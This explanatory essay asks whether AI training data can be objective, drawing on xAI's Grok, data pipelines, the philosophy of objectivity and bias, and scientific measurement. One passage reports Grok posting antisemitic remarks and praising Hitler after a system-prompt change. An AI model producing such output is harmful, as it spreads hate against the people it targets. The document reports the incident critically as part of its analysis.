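# Can Training Data Be Objective? Human Bias and Learning Truth from the Internet

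## What is the objection to learning truth from human data?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers build it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, to fit an enormous quantity of writing that comes directly or indirectly from people. The text, images or records used for this are called training data. Some developers want to build a truth-seeking AI, a system whose stated aim is to believe and say what is true, no matter who disagrees. Critics object that no neutral data exists for such a system to learn from, so it can only repeat the biases of whoever wrote, chose, labelled and filtered its training data.

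The developer most closely tied to the aim is xAI, which Elon Musk launched in July 2023. Three months earlier, he had complained on Fox News that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, said "untruthful things" because OpenAI had trained it to be politically correct. According to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, he promised a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". xAI's Grok models grew out of that promise.

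SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and then had to explain "truth seeking" to investors. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines it as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", based on evidence, logic and reasoning from first principles. The next sentence of the filing sets a more modest goal of explaining what the universe appears to be doing "as accurately as current knowledge allows", which leaves room for error and revision.

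In its filing, SpaceX presents human data as a strength. Grok can draw on roughly 350 million posts a day from X, the social network under the same ownership, and SpaceX argues that such current and varied opinion makes Grok's answers more objective. About forty pages later, in the risk factors, the company warns that AI models and datasets may "reflect unwanted forms of bias". Both statements can be true, but SpaceX doesn't explain in the filing how the model distinguishes a diverse viewpoint from a mistaken one.

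In July 2025 a US executive order required companies selling AI to the federal government to keep their systems "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Humphreys (2025), a lecturer in cybersecurity and ethics, calls ideology-free AI a fantasy in *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*. He argues that people cannot organise information without projecting a worldview onto it, and that language models learn from information people have organised. He adds, with Grok in mind, that attempts to correct a bias put a different one in its place. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, similarly argues from computer science that all data already results from many decisions, so no system that depends on data is neutral or objective. *Position* (2026) puts the objection bluntly in its subtitle, "Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth". Ground truth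 is the field's term for the values that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model.

### How a language model gets its data

The objection is partly about how training data is produced. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, from a Stanford University centre that studies large AI models, lists the main ways developers get data: taking existing public datasets, crawling the web, reusing data from their own products, licensing it, paying people to write or label it, and generating it with other models. xAI told the centre that it crawls the web, licenses data and generates data. Even the generated data comes indirectly from people, because the models that write it learned from human text.

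A crawler is a program that fetches a web page, follows the links on it, and repeats. xAI runs its own crawler, and the company's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives its purpose as improving language understanding, reasoning and overall capabilities. Someone has to decide where a crawler starts, how often it returns to a site and what it does when a site's owner refuses it. Text extraction software then strips menus, advertisements and page code and keeps what looks like the body of the document. Rules written by an engineer determine whether the software keeps reader comments, tables and picture captions.

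Filtering follows. For one group of public datasets, xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* names three operations:

- Quality filtering, in which a rule or a classifier decides which documents stay in the corpus, the large collection of text that the model will learn from.
- Deduplication, which removes copies. It embodies a judgement about how much repetition should count, because a claim that ten thousand pages have copied from one another may shrink to a single appearance.
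- Safety filtering, which removes material the developer considers harmful.

Such filters can remove more than intended. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Dodge and colleagues that filtering a large web corpus for pornography and hate speech had also removed legitimate websites about same-sex marriage.

Developers then set the proportions, so a small collection that they trust can count for more than its share of the text. In 2020, OpenAI published the size of each dataset used to train GPT-3 and its weight in the training mix, but it has released no comparable detail for newer models. xAI went to court against a California law that requires disclosure, and Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its argument that details of its datasets are "highly valuable — and kept secret". Outsiders know that people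 chose the proportions but mostly do not know what they chose.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over the corpus, this penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If eight in ten passages with a given opening continue one way and two in ten continue another, the best-scoring model assigns those continuations probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, regardless of which one is true.

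Rehak also argues from this that truth and accuracy are not relevant criteria for a language model's output at all. This is a separate objection about what training rewards, and it would still apply to a model trained only on carefully checked encyclopaedias. It fits pretraining better than the next stage, where developers can reward a model for correct answers.

The next stage is post-training, in which the model learns further from examples, ratings or checked answers that shape how it responds. In a common version, people ask the model questions and grade its replies. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one account in which pretraining teaches the model a range of characters it could adopt, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Human choice is most direct in post-training, because someone writes the grading instructions and someone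 else applies them. Rehak notes that companies outsource much of this labour to the Global South. According to Humphreys, studies have found that learning to copy people's answers pulls a model towards the beliefs of the people training it.

Choosing training data is hard even for a developer who wants only facts, as Musk's search for material shows. In June 2025 he asked X users to post things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", so that xAI could train Grok on them. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Somebody at xAI had to sort the true submissions from the false, and the request had already favoured one kind of fact over others. More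 recent additions are less contentious, but they are also choices. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports extra training on anonymised work sessions from Cursor, a coding tool, and in August 2026 Musk told SpaceX staff that Grok would learn from their work too, according to *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

After training, developers also write a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the chatbot receives with every conversation. In July 2025 xAI changed Grok's system prompt to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. The experts Czopek consulted thought that the instructions and Grok's training data had both probably contributed. This complicates the objection a little. Because a sentence or two of instructions can slant a chatbot's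 answers, a slant is not, by itself, evidence that the training data is slanted.

### The argument in five steps

None of these critics numbers the steps, and they do not all take every one. Put together, the case runs like this:

1. Every dataset results from human choices.
2. Those choices express a perspective.
3. Data that expresses a perspective is biased.
4. A model that learns from biased data inherits the bias.
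5. So no model can learn the truth from data.

Critics support the claim about choices in the most detail. Rehak gives the example of a city measuring its air quality. Officials cannot measure everything, so they must choose which particle sizes to count, how high to mount the sensors, and whether to put them in parks, streets or kindergartens. He therefore borrows the slogan that "raw data is an oxymoron". He accepts that some data decisions, such as those in weather records or astronomy, are less contested, but he argues that the serious problems begin when data represents social life.

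To show how choices about data reflect a perspective, he uses the example of software that predicts where crime will happen. If the software is given the types and locations of past crimes, it marks certain neighbourhoods as future hot spots. If it is also given the money value of the damage, it will mainly mark business districts and financial centres. The choice between the two maps depends on someone's view of which crimes matter. Humphreys finds the same thing in library catalogues. The Dewey decimal system gives about 65 of its 100 sections on religion to Christianity and one to Islam, because the library where it originated focused strongly on Christianity.

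Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020) make the strongest version of this part of the case in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. They write that, from the standpoint of feminism or critical race studies, the collection and curation of data "can never be objective". But their next sentence covers only datasets that aim "to represent humans and their behaviour", which excludes a table of tide heights. To apply the five-step argument to all data, someone would have to extend their claim and explain what perspective a tide table expresses.

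The argument works only if "biased" keeps one meaning throughout, but the word can mean one-sided, unfair or inaccurate. For example, one of the two crime maps shows where crimes are most frequent and the other shows where they are most costly, so they could both be correct. Calling them biased because they reflect a perspective does not show that either contains an error.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) provides direct evidence on whether models inherit bias from their data. It measured the political leaning of training corpora and of the models trained on them, and found a high correlation between the two. It leaves for later research how political stance relates to factual accuracy, which is the relation the five-step argument most needs. Leavy and colleagues are also more cautious than the argument, writing that a worldview in the data "may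 be assimilated" by an AI system. Establishing that it must be assimilated would require showing that nothing in training can weaken or remove it.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a dataset that misleads about some things can still inform about others. The argument also needs the premise that a learner with some bias cannot learn any truth. Few people would accept that premise when it is stated explicitly, because it applies to human beings too. Every student learns from textbooks that somebody selected and from teachers with opinions. A defender of the argument can reply that students also have eyes and hands and can test what they read, while a language model has only the text. That is a serious reply, but it changes the question to whether a model has any outside check, meaning a test of a claim that does not rest on what people say about it.

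The critics mostly draw practical conclusions. Leavy and colleagues want curators to choose deliberately which ideas of race, gender and class a dataset should pass on. Humphreys wants users to ask whose worldview they are getting. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* says neutral data "might be an unreachable goal" and calls for documentation so that people can trace a model's behaviour to its source. None of these proposals depends on truth being unattainable.

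### Three conclusions that need separating

People who accept the objection may have any of three conclusions in mind. The weakest is that data is never free of choices, a stronger one is that data is always wrong somewhere, and the strongest is that truth cannot be learned from data. Rehak's air sensors show that the first can be true without the second. An official chose the park where a sensor stands, but the sensor's reading may still be exactly right for the air around it. The error would be to report that reading as the air quality of the whole city.

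Humphreys uses the Mercator projection to support the objection, but the example also shows that data can be full of choices and still let a reader recover the truth. A globe can't be flattened without distortion, so the mapmaker had to choose a projection, and this one makes Greenland look about as big as Africa. Africa is in fact 14 times larger, as Humphreys points out, and a reader can work out roughly that figure from the map. Mercator's method stretches lengths at latitude φ by a factor of 1/cos φ in both directions, so it inflates areas by 1/cos²φ. That factor is 1 at the equator, at most about 1.6 in Africa, and more than 10 in the middle of Greenland. Dividing the mapped area of each narrow strip of latitude by its factor restores the true proportions.

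The map's distortion is easy to correct for because it follows a rule that anyone can look up, but nobody has such a rule for the distortions in internet text.

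## What do "objective" and "biased" mean when said of data?

A distortion is a departure from something. Mercator's map departs from the globe, but it is much less clear what a biased collection of text departs from, and people who call data biased often don't say. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 155 gave no working definition of the word. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) sorted 6,520 articles by topic. "Bias" means a social harm in some of those articles and a statistical setting that engineers adjust on purpose in others.

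"Objective" has the same problem. Philosophers of science have meant at least four things by it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*:

- Faithfulness to facts. A claim is objective if it correctly describes some part of the world.
- Freedom from value judgments. Moral and political values play no part in how people gather evidence or decide what it supports, though they may still guide which questions people ask. Philosophers dispute whether science can or should meet this standard.
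- Freedom from personal bias. The result doesn't depend on the wishes, loyalties or paymaster of whoever produced it.
- Survival of criticism in a community. People with different assumptions have had a fair chance to attack the result and it has held up, an idea that the philosopher Helen Longino developed.

A dataset can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a drug company publishes only its favourable trials, every number may be accurate, but the collection still depends on who paid for it. An automatic weather station with a faulty sensor gives wrong readings, even though nobody's interests influence them. In experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists often disagreed about whether tissue samples were benign or cancerous. The tumours existed regardless of the pathologists' values, but the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that choosing a cautious classification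 required a value judgment, because it meant weighing the harm of underestimating the risk.

The developers and officials in this debate don't all want the same kind of objectivity either. SpaceX promises to pursue what is "objectively true", which means faithfulness to facts. The 2025 executive order calls for systems free from "ideological bias", which is closer to freedom from value judgments, and a chatbot could meet one standard without meeting the other.

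### The view from nowhere

When critics say that no data is neutral, they often have in mind a very demanding version of faithfulness to facts, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel named the "view from nowhere" in 1986. He described three steps towards it:

1. Recognise that things around us cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies.
2. Recognise that the same things also affect one another, and would exist if nobody perceived them, so their true nature need not resemble how they appear to us.
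3. Form a conception of that true nature which doesn't depend on any perspective.

For example, one person may find a room hot and another find it cold, but the room has one temperature, and a physicist can use it to explain both reactions. The view from nowhere is attractive largely because it offers a way to settle disagreements by the facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the prospects of reaching such a view "fairly slim". Evidence alone rarely settles which theory is right, and observations depend partly on the observer's concepts, which philosophers call theory-ladenness. But objectivity in Nagel's sense comes in degrees. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) quotes his description of stepping back from a view, treating it as one appearance among others, and then repeating the process to get "a still more objective conception". Someone who never reaches a fully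 objective view can still make progress, as people did when they replaced "it feels cold" with a temperature reading.

Lopez-Paz, an AI researcher at Meta, wants to make the idea of objectivity usable in machine learning. He follows the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a fact is objective if it stays the same under every relevant change of viewpoint. For example, in relativity, an object's length depends on how fast the observer is moving, but the space-time interval, which combines distance and time, is the same for all observers. The frequency of a statement in a corpus fails this test because it depends on who compiled the corpus.

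Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a language model might offer a "view from everywhere" instead, because it has learned from people of many identities without having any of them. He leaves open whether it would reason impartially or merely average the opinions in its corpus. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, reply that a model always answers from a position set by its corpus, its post-training, its system prompt and the conversation so far. They seem to be right, but having a position doesn't make an answer false.

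### Five senses of bias

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is its expected value minus the true value:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

The expected value is the average result if someone repeated the same procedure many times, so bias is the error that remains after averaging. Varoquaux (2024), in *When AIs must overcome the data*, gives an example from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when prediction software consistently underestimated hospital stays. The software had learned only from completed stays, and at that point only the milder cases had gone home. Suppose half of all patients stay 5 days and half stay 25, so that the true average is 15. Ten days into the outbreak, every completed stay is 5 days long, and the bias is 5 − 15 = −10 days. Adding records from a thousand more hospitals would make the estimate steadier but no closer to 15.

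Removing statistical bias can make an estimate less accurate. An estimate's average squared error equals its bias squared plus its variance, which is the scatter from one sample to the next. An unbiased estimate with a variance of 9 has an average squared error of 9, while an estimate with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an average squared error of 5. Waters and Honenberger (2025) cite this trade-off in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* as one reason the more biased of two systems can be more accurate.

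The other senses are these:

- Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the cases in a dataset and the population that people use it to represent. It was the cause of the trouble with the hospital stays.
- Measurement bias arises when an instrument, or a stand-in for the thing of interest, is off in a consistent direction. Arrests are a stand-in for crimes, and if police patrol one district more heavily they will make more arrests there for the same amount of crime.
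- Departure from a moral or social norm is what most people mean by racial or gender bias. A company's salary records may be correct to the penny and still show that it underpaid women.
- Inductive bias belongs to the learner and not to the data. It consists of the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well.

Accuracy and social norms can conflict. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) contrasts two ideas of an unbiased model, one that faithfully reflects an unequal reality and one that treats all groups equally, and notes that machine learning research generally adopts equal treatment. Suppose nine in ten nurses in some country are women. A model that makes nine in ten of its fictional nurses women is unbiased by the standard of reflecting reality but biased by the standard of equal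 treatment. If the developer adjusts the model to make half of them men, it becomes biased by the first standard and unbiased by the second.

### Biased relative to what?

In *Bias* (2022), Thomas Kelly gives a general account that covers most of these senses. He argues that to be biased is to depart systematically from a norm or a standard of correctness. A biased coin departs from the standard of a fair coin, and a biased referee departs from the norm of impartiality. Accusing someone of bias therefore presupposes a standard, and people who disagree about the standard will disagree about whether that person is biased.

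Kelly's account probably counts too much as bias. A critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a basketball referee who has misunderstood one rule and makes the same wrong call against both teams equally often. His calls depart systematically from the rules, but most people would say he is incompetent, not biased. Kelly responds to similar cases, such as someone who always makes the same mistake in long division, by saying that he is refining the concept for theoretical use, not trying to match every ordinary use of the word.

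Johnson (2024) offers a rival account in *Varieties of Bias*, treating bias as whatever lets a person or a machine reach a conclusion when the evidence leaves several open. Human eyes, for example, receive a flat image that could come from many different scenes, and the visual system settles on one by assuming that light comes from above. Johnson counts this assumption as a bias, and usually a helpful one. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many standard cases of bias have little to do with gaps in the evidence. Berker goes further in *Comments on Kelly* (2025) and argues against any neutral sense of the word. The dispute matters less for data than it might seem, because even on Johnson's account, anyone who calls a particular bias bad has to say what it does badly.

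Varoquaux makes the same point about data. He defines bias as a gap between the available data and the behaviour that someone wants, and infers that there is "no such thing as unbiased data". For example, the same hospital patient register is a complete record of who was treated there and a very poor sample for estimating the city's health. Calling data "unbiased" is therefore incomplete without a stated use, though people can leave the use unstated when it is obvious, as with a table of rainfall.

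It is not obvious what a general chatbot is for. Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that calling something biased implies a standard it is biased relative to, and argue that the general use of language models provides no such standard. They want to abandon the idea of an unbiased output. That seems right for a short story or a summary of a war, but too strong for plain factual questions. If someone asks how many moons Mars has, the standard is the actual number, which is two.

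Truth is a less complete standard for longer answers, since it rules out false sentences but doesn't determine which true ones to include. The philosopher Philip Kitcher points out that there are far too many truths, and that most of them, such as the total number of offsides in a minor football competition, interest no one. Anyone who writes an encyclopaedia, or trains a model to summarise one, has to choose among them.

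### Why a learner needs a bias

Even with perfect data, a learner has to generalize beyond the examples it has seen. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that it cannot do this without some inductive bias. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal to illustrate the problem.

Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. Three yes-or-no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule for predicting which bowls are tasty must give a verdict on all eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Every kind of bowl that the learner tastes eliminates half of the rules that remain. After six kinds, 256 ÷ 2⁶ = 4 rules are left. Suppose none of the six was tasty, and the learner has yet to try the two kinds that are both hot and bright:

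| Remaining rule | Hot, bright, not smelly | Hot, bright, smelly |
|---|---|---|
| Never tasty | Not tasty | Not tasty |
| Tasty only if hot, bright and smelly | Not tasty | Tasty |
| Tasty only if hot, bright and not smelly | Tasty | Not tasty |
| Tasty whenever hot and bright | Tasty | Tasty |

All four rules fit the six tastings perfectly. For each untried bowl, two rules predict that it is tasty and two predict that it isn't. A learner with no preference among the rules can only guess. It could taste the last two bowls, but then it would have nothing left to predict. A learner that prefers simple rules will choose "never tasty", and whether that is wise depends on the world, not on the six tastings.

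David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996. Averaged over all possible rules, every learner gets about 50% of unseen yes-or-no cases right. He concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average gives every possible rule equal weight, which amounts to assuming that past cases carry no information about new ones, and so that learning is impossible. They conclude from the theorem only that no method can learn from data without some assumption.

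The actual world seems to be easier to learn about. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured how far a computer could compress real datasets. Real data compresses a great deal because it contains regular patterns, whereas random data hardly compresses at all. Neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, also favour simple patterns. GPT-3 reliably favoured number sequences that a short formula could generate, and so did untrained versions of the model with random parameters. The untrained versions had processed no text, so this preference can't have come from the opinions of people on the internet.

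A preference for simple explanations can also mislead. Lopez-Paz describes an image classifier trained on photographs of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly on sand. It learned to classify green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels, and memorised the exceptions. It got every training picture right but misclassified new pictures of cows on beaches. The labels were all correct, and the fault was in how the classifier generalised from them. People noticed the fault because they tested the classifier on photographs where the background colour didn't match the animal's usual one.

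### A thermometer, a census and a news archive

A thermometer that always reads two degrees high has a statistical bias of +2, caused by measurement. It has no sampling bias and violates no social norm. Its readings are free of values and personal interest, but they are not faithful to the facts. The error is easy to correct. The thermometer reads 2 °C in melting ice instead of 0 °C, so we can subtract two degrees from every reading. It is already unbiased as a record of change, because it shows a three-degree rise as a three-degree rise.

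A census that records every household accurately but leaves out the homeless has sampling bias, even though every entry is true. In a city of one million people, 10,000 of them homeless, it would count 990,000. That total is only 1% too low, which is good enough for planning the water supply, but the census is useless for estimating homelessness because it gives zero. The omission may also be unfair if the government distributes money by headcount. Unlike the thermometer's error, this one can't be corrected using the census alone, so someone has to count the people who are missing.

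The news archive is the hardest of the three. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a city's population and commits 100 of the city's 1,000 crimes in a year, also 10%. An editor who wants the group to look dangerous collects accurate reports of all 100 of those crimes but only 10 of the other 900. The archive then holds 110 true reports, and 91% of them are about crimes by the minority. Fact-checking would remove none of them, but a reader who took the archive as representative of crime in the city would greatly overestimate the minority's share, and a language model that learned to match its frequencies would make the same error.

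Each item in the archive is accurate, but the collection as a whole is misleading. It has sampling bias, reflects the editor's personal bias, and treats a group unfairly. It would still be a good source for whether a particular robbery took place. Nozick's idea of changing the viewpoint helps separate facts about individual events from figures that depend on the editor's selection. Under a different editor, the robbery would still have happened, but the 91% would almost certainly change. This comparison requires a second archive with a different slant, so it would not reveal the prejudice if every editor in the city shared it.

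### Where the five-step argument changes meaning

Premise (3) of the objection was that data expressing a perspective is biased. If "biased" means only that somebody selected the data from a point of view, the premise is true almost by definition, and it holds for the census, the archive and the rainfall table. But the conclusion that no model can learn the truth follows only if "biased" means systematically wrong about the question at hand. In that sense the premise is often false, as it is for Rehak's air sensor in the park. Conversely, the thermometer is wrong without expressing any perspective.

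The social sense of "bias" makes this mistake easier to make, because unfairness and error often occur together, as they do in the archive. But the salary records are unfair and still accurate. Inductive bias doesn't support the argument either, because a learner without it couldn't learn the truth from any data, however neutral.

In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Antony (2022) describes a related problem she calls the "Bias Paradox". Feminist philosophers criticised the ideal of impartiality as impossible, but also criticised male scholars for being partial. Antony asks what was wrong with the men's partiality if nobody can be impartial. She answers that bias is bad when it operates in the wrong circumstances and leads people astray. A critic of training data can make the same argument, but must then name the question a dataset is meant to answer and show that the dataset pushes the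 answer away from the truth.

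## Can anything be recorded without human choices?

The objection begins with the premise that every dataset results from human choices. Philosophers and historians have argued for more than a century that choices and theories go into even instrument readings, which look like the best counterexample because a rain gauge fills up whether or not anyone is watching.

Barrowman's *Why Data Is Never Raw* (2018) reprints an early example from the French physicist Pierre Duhem. A visitor to a laboratory sees a physicist watching an iron bar swing while a mirror on the bar throws a moving spot of light onto a ruler. If the visitor asks what he is doing, the physicist will say he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil, without mentioning the bar or the light. Both can see the spot move, but the physicist needs a theory of electricity to work out the resistance from that movement.

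### Theory-ladenness

The philosophers Norwood Russell Hanson, in 1958, and Thomas Kuhn, in 1962, extended this to science in general, arguing that observations are theory-laden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of the claim, one about meaning and one about perception.

The claim about meaning is that the words in an observation report get part of their meaning from a theory. A rod has the same length for every observer in Newton's physics but not in Einstein's, so a Newtonian and an Einsteinian who both write down "one metre" don't mean quite the same thing. If every report depends partly on a theory, there is no neutral language of observation for comparing two theories.

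The claim about perception is that a scientist's theory also affects what they see. Kuhn wrote that scientists from different traditions "see different things when they look from the same point". In the standard example, the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watch the sun at the horizon in the evening. Tycho, who thought the sun circled the earth, sees the sun go down, while Kepler, who thought the earth turned, sees the horizon come up.

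The same two astronomers also show the limits of the argument. Kepler worked out the orbit of Mars from Tycho's measurements and abandoned a circular orbit because it missed some of Tycho's positions by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Both men had started out believing that heavenly motions were built from circles, so the measurements counted against an assumption they shared, even though Tycho had recorded them with the wrong theory of the solar system in mind. A follower of Kuhn could reply that the two agreed about geometry and about how to measure an angle. They did, which means that observers with rival theories can have enough in common to test those theories.

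### Raw and cooked data

Geoffrey Bowker, a professor of informatics, wrote that raw data is "both an oxymoron and a bad idea", a line that critics such as Rehak now repeat. People tend to leave out the rest of his sentence, which recommends cooking data with care. That advice would make no sense if all cooked data were equally misleading.

Gitelman's *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013), a collection of essays by historians and media scholars, took its title from Bowker. In the introduction, she and Virginia Jackson call the title a "friendly reminder" and doubt that anyone could disagree with it. They argue that somebody has to pick data out of a continuous blur of events, which already takes interpretation. They also deny that they are calling objectivity bad or mythical. Critics of AI who use the slogan to argue that truth is out of reach are making a much stronger claim than Gitelman and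 Jackson did.

Barrowman uses a sound meter in a factory to show that "raw" is a relative term. The meter registers changes in air pressure, converts them into loudness by adjusting for the pitches that human ears hear best, and averages the result over time. It may also discard a sudden crash or a car horn. The operator who downloads the averages treats them as raw data, and the manager may treat the operator's summary the same way. Whether the meter should discard the crash depends on what is being studied. Someone studying the steady hum of the machines would want it removed, but someone studying damage to workers' hearing would need it.

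### When does something become data?

The philosopher Sabina Leonelli goes further than Bowker and asks whether anything is data by itself. In *What distinguishes data from models?* (Leonelli, 2019), she criticises what she calls the representational view. On that view, a biologist who measures a cell and types the figure into a spreadsheet has captured a feature of the world. The view also holds that the figure's content is then fixed, whoever uses it, and that any later mistake lies in the analysis.

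Leonelli instead proposes a relational view, in which an object is data only when someone treats it as potential evidence for a claim. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Scientific Research and Big Data*, gives the example of a tourist's photograph of a plant in a remote region. The photograph becomes data when a botanist uses it to study the plants that grow there, and stops being data if botanists lose interest in it. In an earlier book, she also required that people format and handle the object so that others can share and analyse it.

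The relational view fits training data well. A forum post about a bad back became data only when a crawler collected it. The same post could be good evidence of how people spell, fair evidence of how they describe pain, and poor evidence of what causes back pain.

Leonelli's view doesn't mean that scientists decide what their data show. The botanist's interest turned the photograph into data, but it didn't change the shape of the leaves. Sterner (2018), a philosopher who reviewed her book, rejects the worry that it separates data from objectivity, because she explains how scientists value things as evidence without reducing evidence to anyone's wishes.

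Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, accept both that people make data and that data represent the world, sometimes wrongly. Their main example is a rain gauge that reads 35 mm on a windy day, when wind has carried some of the rain past the opening. A meteorologist who knows the wind speed might correct the reading to 41 mm. Another who already knows the rainfall can use the same reading to estimate the wind speed. Neither can use it to estimate the mass of a distant asteroid, because the asteroid had no part in filling the gauge. The uncorrected reading is too low, but it is still enough to show that more than 10 mm fell.

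### Fresh craters and small digits

Two datasets illustrate such choices. The first is a catalogue of "fresh" craters on Mars, which planetary scientists compiled from orbital photographs. They counted a crater as fresh only if it appeared in one image and was missing from an earlier image of the same place. As *Position* points out, this definition excludes new craters at sites that nobody had photographed beforehand.

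In later work, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Observational Biases When Detecting New Impacts* (2022), Wagstaff, Daubar and colleagues trained an image classifier on the catalogue, ran it over 112,207 images and inspected the 1,000 candidates it was most confident about. They found 169 fresh craters that met the definition and another 465 that looked just as fresh but had no earlier image to date them by. A definition based on appearance would have counted all 634. There is a good reason for the stricter definition, though, because working out how many craters form each year requires dates.

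The second dataset is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used since the 1990s to train and compare image classifiers. According to *Position*, its creators shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers at the time had little memory. This removed about 95% of each image's pixels. Thousands of classifiers have since learned to read digits only at that size, and people still have to shrink a modern scan before such a classifier can process it.

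So a decision about memory in the 1990s still limits what these programs can do. But a 7 at 28 by 28 pixels is nearly always recognisable as a 7, and the shrinking doesn't favour one digit over another in any obvious way. The loss would matter much more to someone trying to identify the writer from fine details of the pen stroke.

Choices can do more harm when they are hidden. *Position* cites research on public collections of MRI scans whose creators had processed the images without documenting it. The processing made the researchers' task artificially easy, and a model's performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans.

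### Who checks the instrument?

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 1985 that checking an instrument to find out whether a choice has spoiled a measurement leads to circular reasoning. Scientists can tell whether a result is correct only if they know the apparatus works, and they can tell whether the apparatus works only if they know it gives correct results. Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress.

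Collins's main case was the search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In the 1970s some physicists reported detecting them and others found nothing. Nobody could judge a detector by whether it found waves, because physicists disagreed about whether there were any to find. Collins concluded that such disputes end through a mixture of career considerations, the interests of the scientific community and guesses about which line of work will be fruitful. He thought the facts alone had not produced the results, but he didn't consider the results arbitrary.

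Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a philosopher, replied that scientists have ordinary ways out of the circle. They calibrate the apparatus on something they already understand, rule out sources of error one at a time, and build instruments on theories that have passed other tests. In his view, these methods allow a reasoned judgment, although they don't form a mechanical procedure. Collins answered that what counts as "reasonable" is a social matter and doesn't come from physics.

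Bokulich and Parker describe a climate study that used a check like Franklin's. Shaun Marcott and colleagues reconstructed global temperature over the past 11,300 years from fossils, sediments and ice cores at 73 sites. They worried that their method smoothed away short warm spells, which would make recent warmth look too unusual. So they ran artificial temperature records with rapid swings through the same method and measured how much of the swings disappeared. After correcting for this loss, they concluded that recent temperatures were warmer than about 72% of the period, down from about 82% before the correction.

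Collins could fairly ask how the researchers knew that the artificial records resembled the real past, but that question is much narrower than whether the whole reconstruction is worthless. Franklin seems to have the stronger argument here. Scientists don't need to prove an instrument reliable before they use it, as long as its faults have a good chance of showing up somewhere. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Franklin doesn't establish that reasoned judgment makes results depend on the facts alone, which the view from nowhere would require.

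In 2017 physicists got a better check on gravitational-wave detections than anyone had in the 1970s. Detectors in the United States and Italy recorded waves from two colliding neutron stars, and about 1.7 seconds later a satellite detected a burst of gamma rays from the same event. Gamma-ray telescopes work on different principles, so a fault in the wave detectors could hardly explain the burst.

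### Data and phenomena

James Bogen and James Woodward drew a distinction in 1988 that helps explain why such checks work. They used "data" to mean the records an experiment produces, which depend on the apparatus, the place and the people involved. They used "phenomena" to mean the stable features of the world that scientists use those records to find. For example, lead melts at about 327 °C. A student who melts a sample ten times may get ten slightly different readings, none of them exactly 327, because of draughts, impurities and an imperfect thermometer. Those readings depend on the student's setup, but someone else could find the same melting point with a different kind of thermometer.

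Leonelli thinks this fails to explain how data so bound up with the place that produced them can be the final test of theories. She also disagrees that data stay where they were made, since biologists constantly reuse one another's records through shared databases. The distinction is still useful for the five-step argument, which moves from a premise about data to a conclusion about truth. The melting point of lead, for example, does not depend on the choices reflected in every one of the student's readings.

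### When does a choice distort?

Only some of the human choices behind a record make it biased. Choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit distorts nothing, because the formula F = 1.8C + 32 converts every reading exactly and anyone can reverse it. A reader might still wrongly conclude that 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C, but converting the temperatures to 68 °F and 50 °F exposes the mistake.

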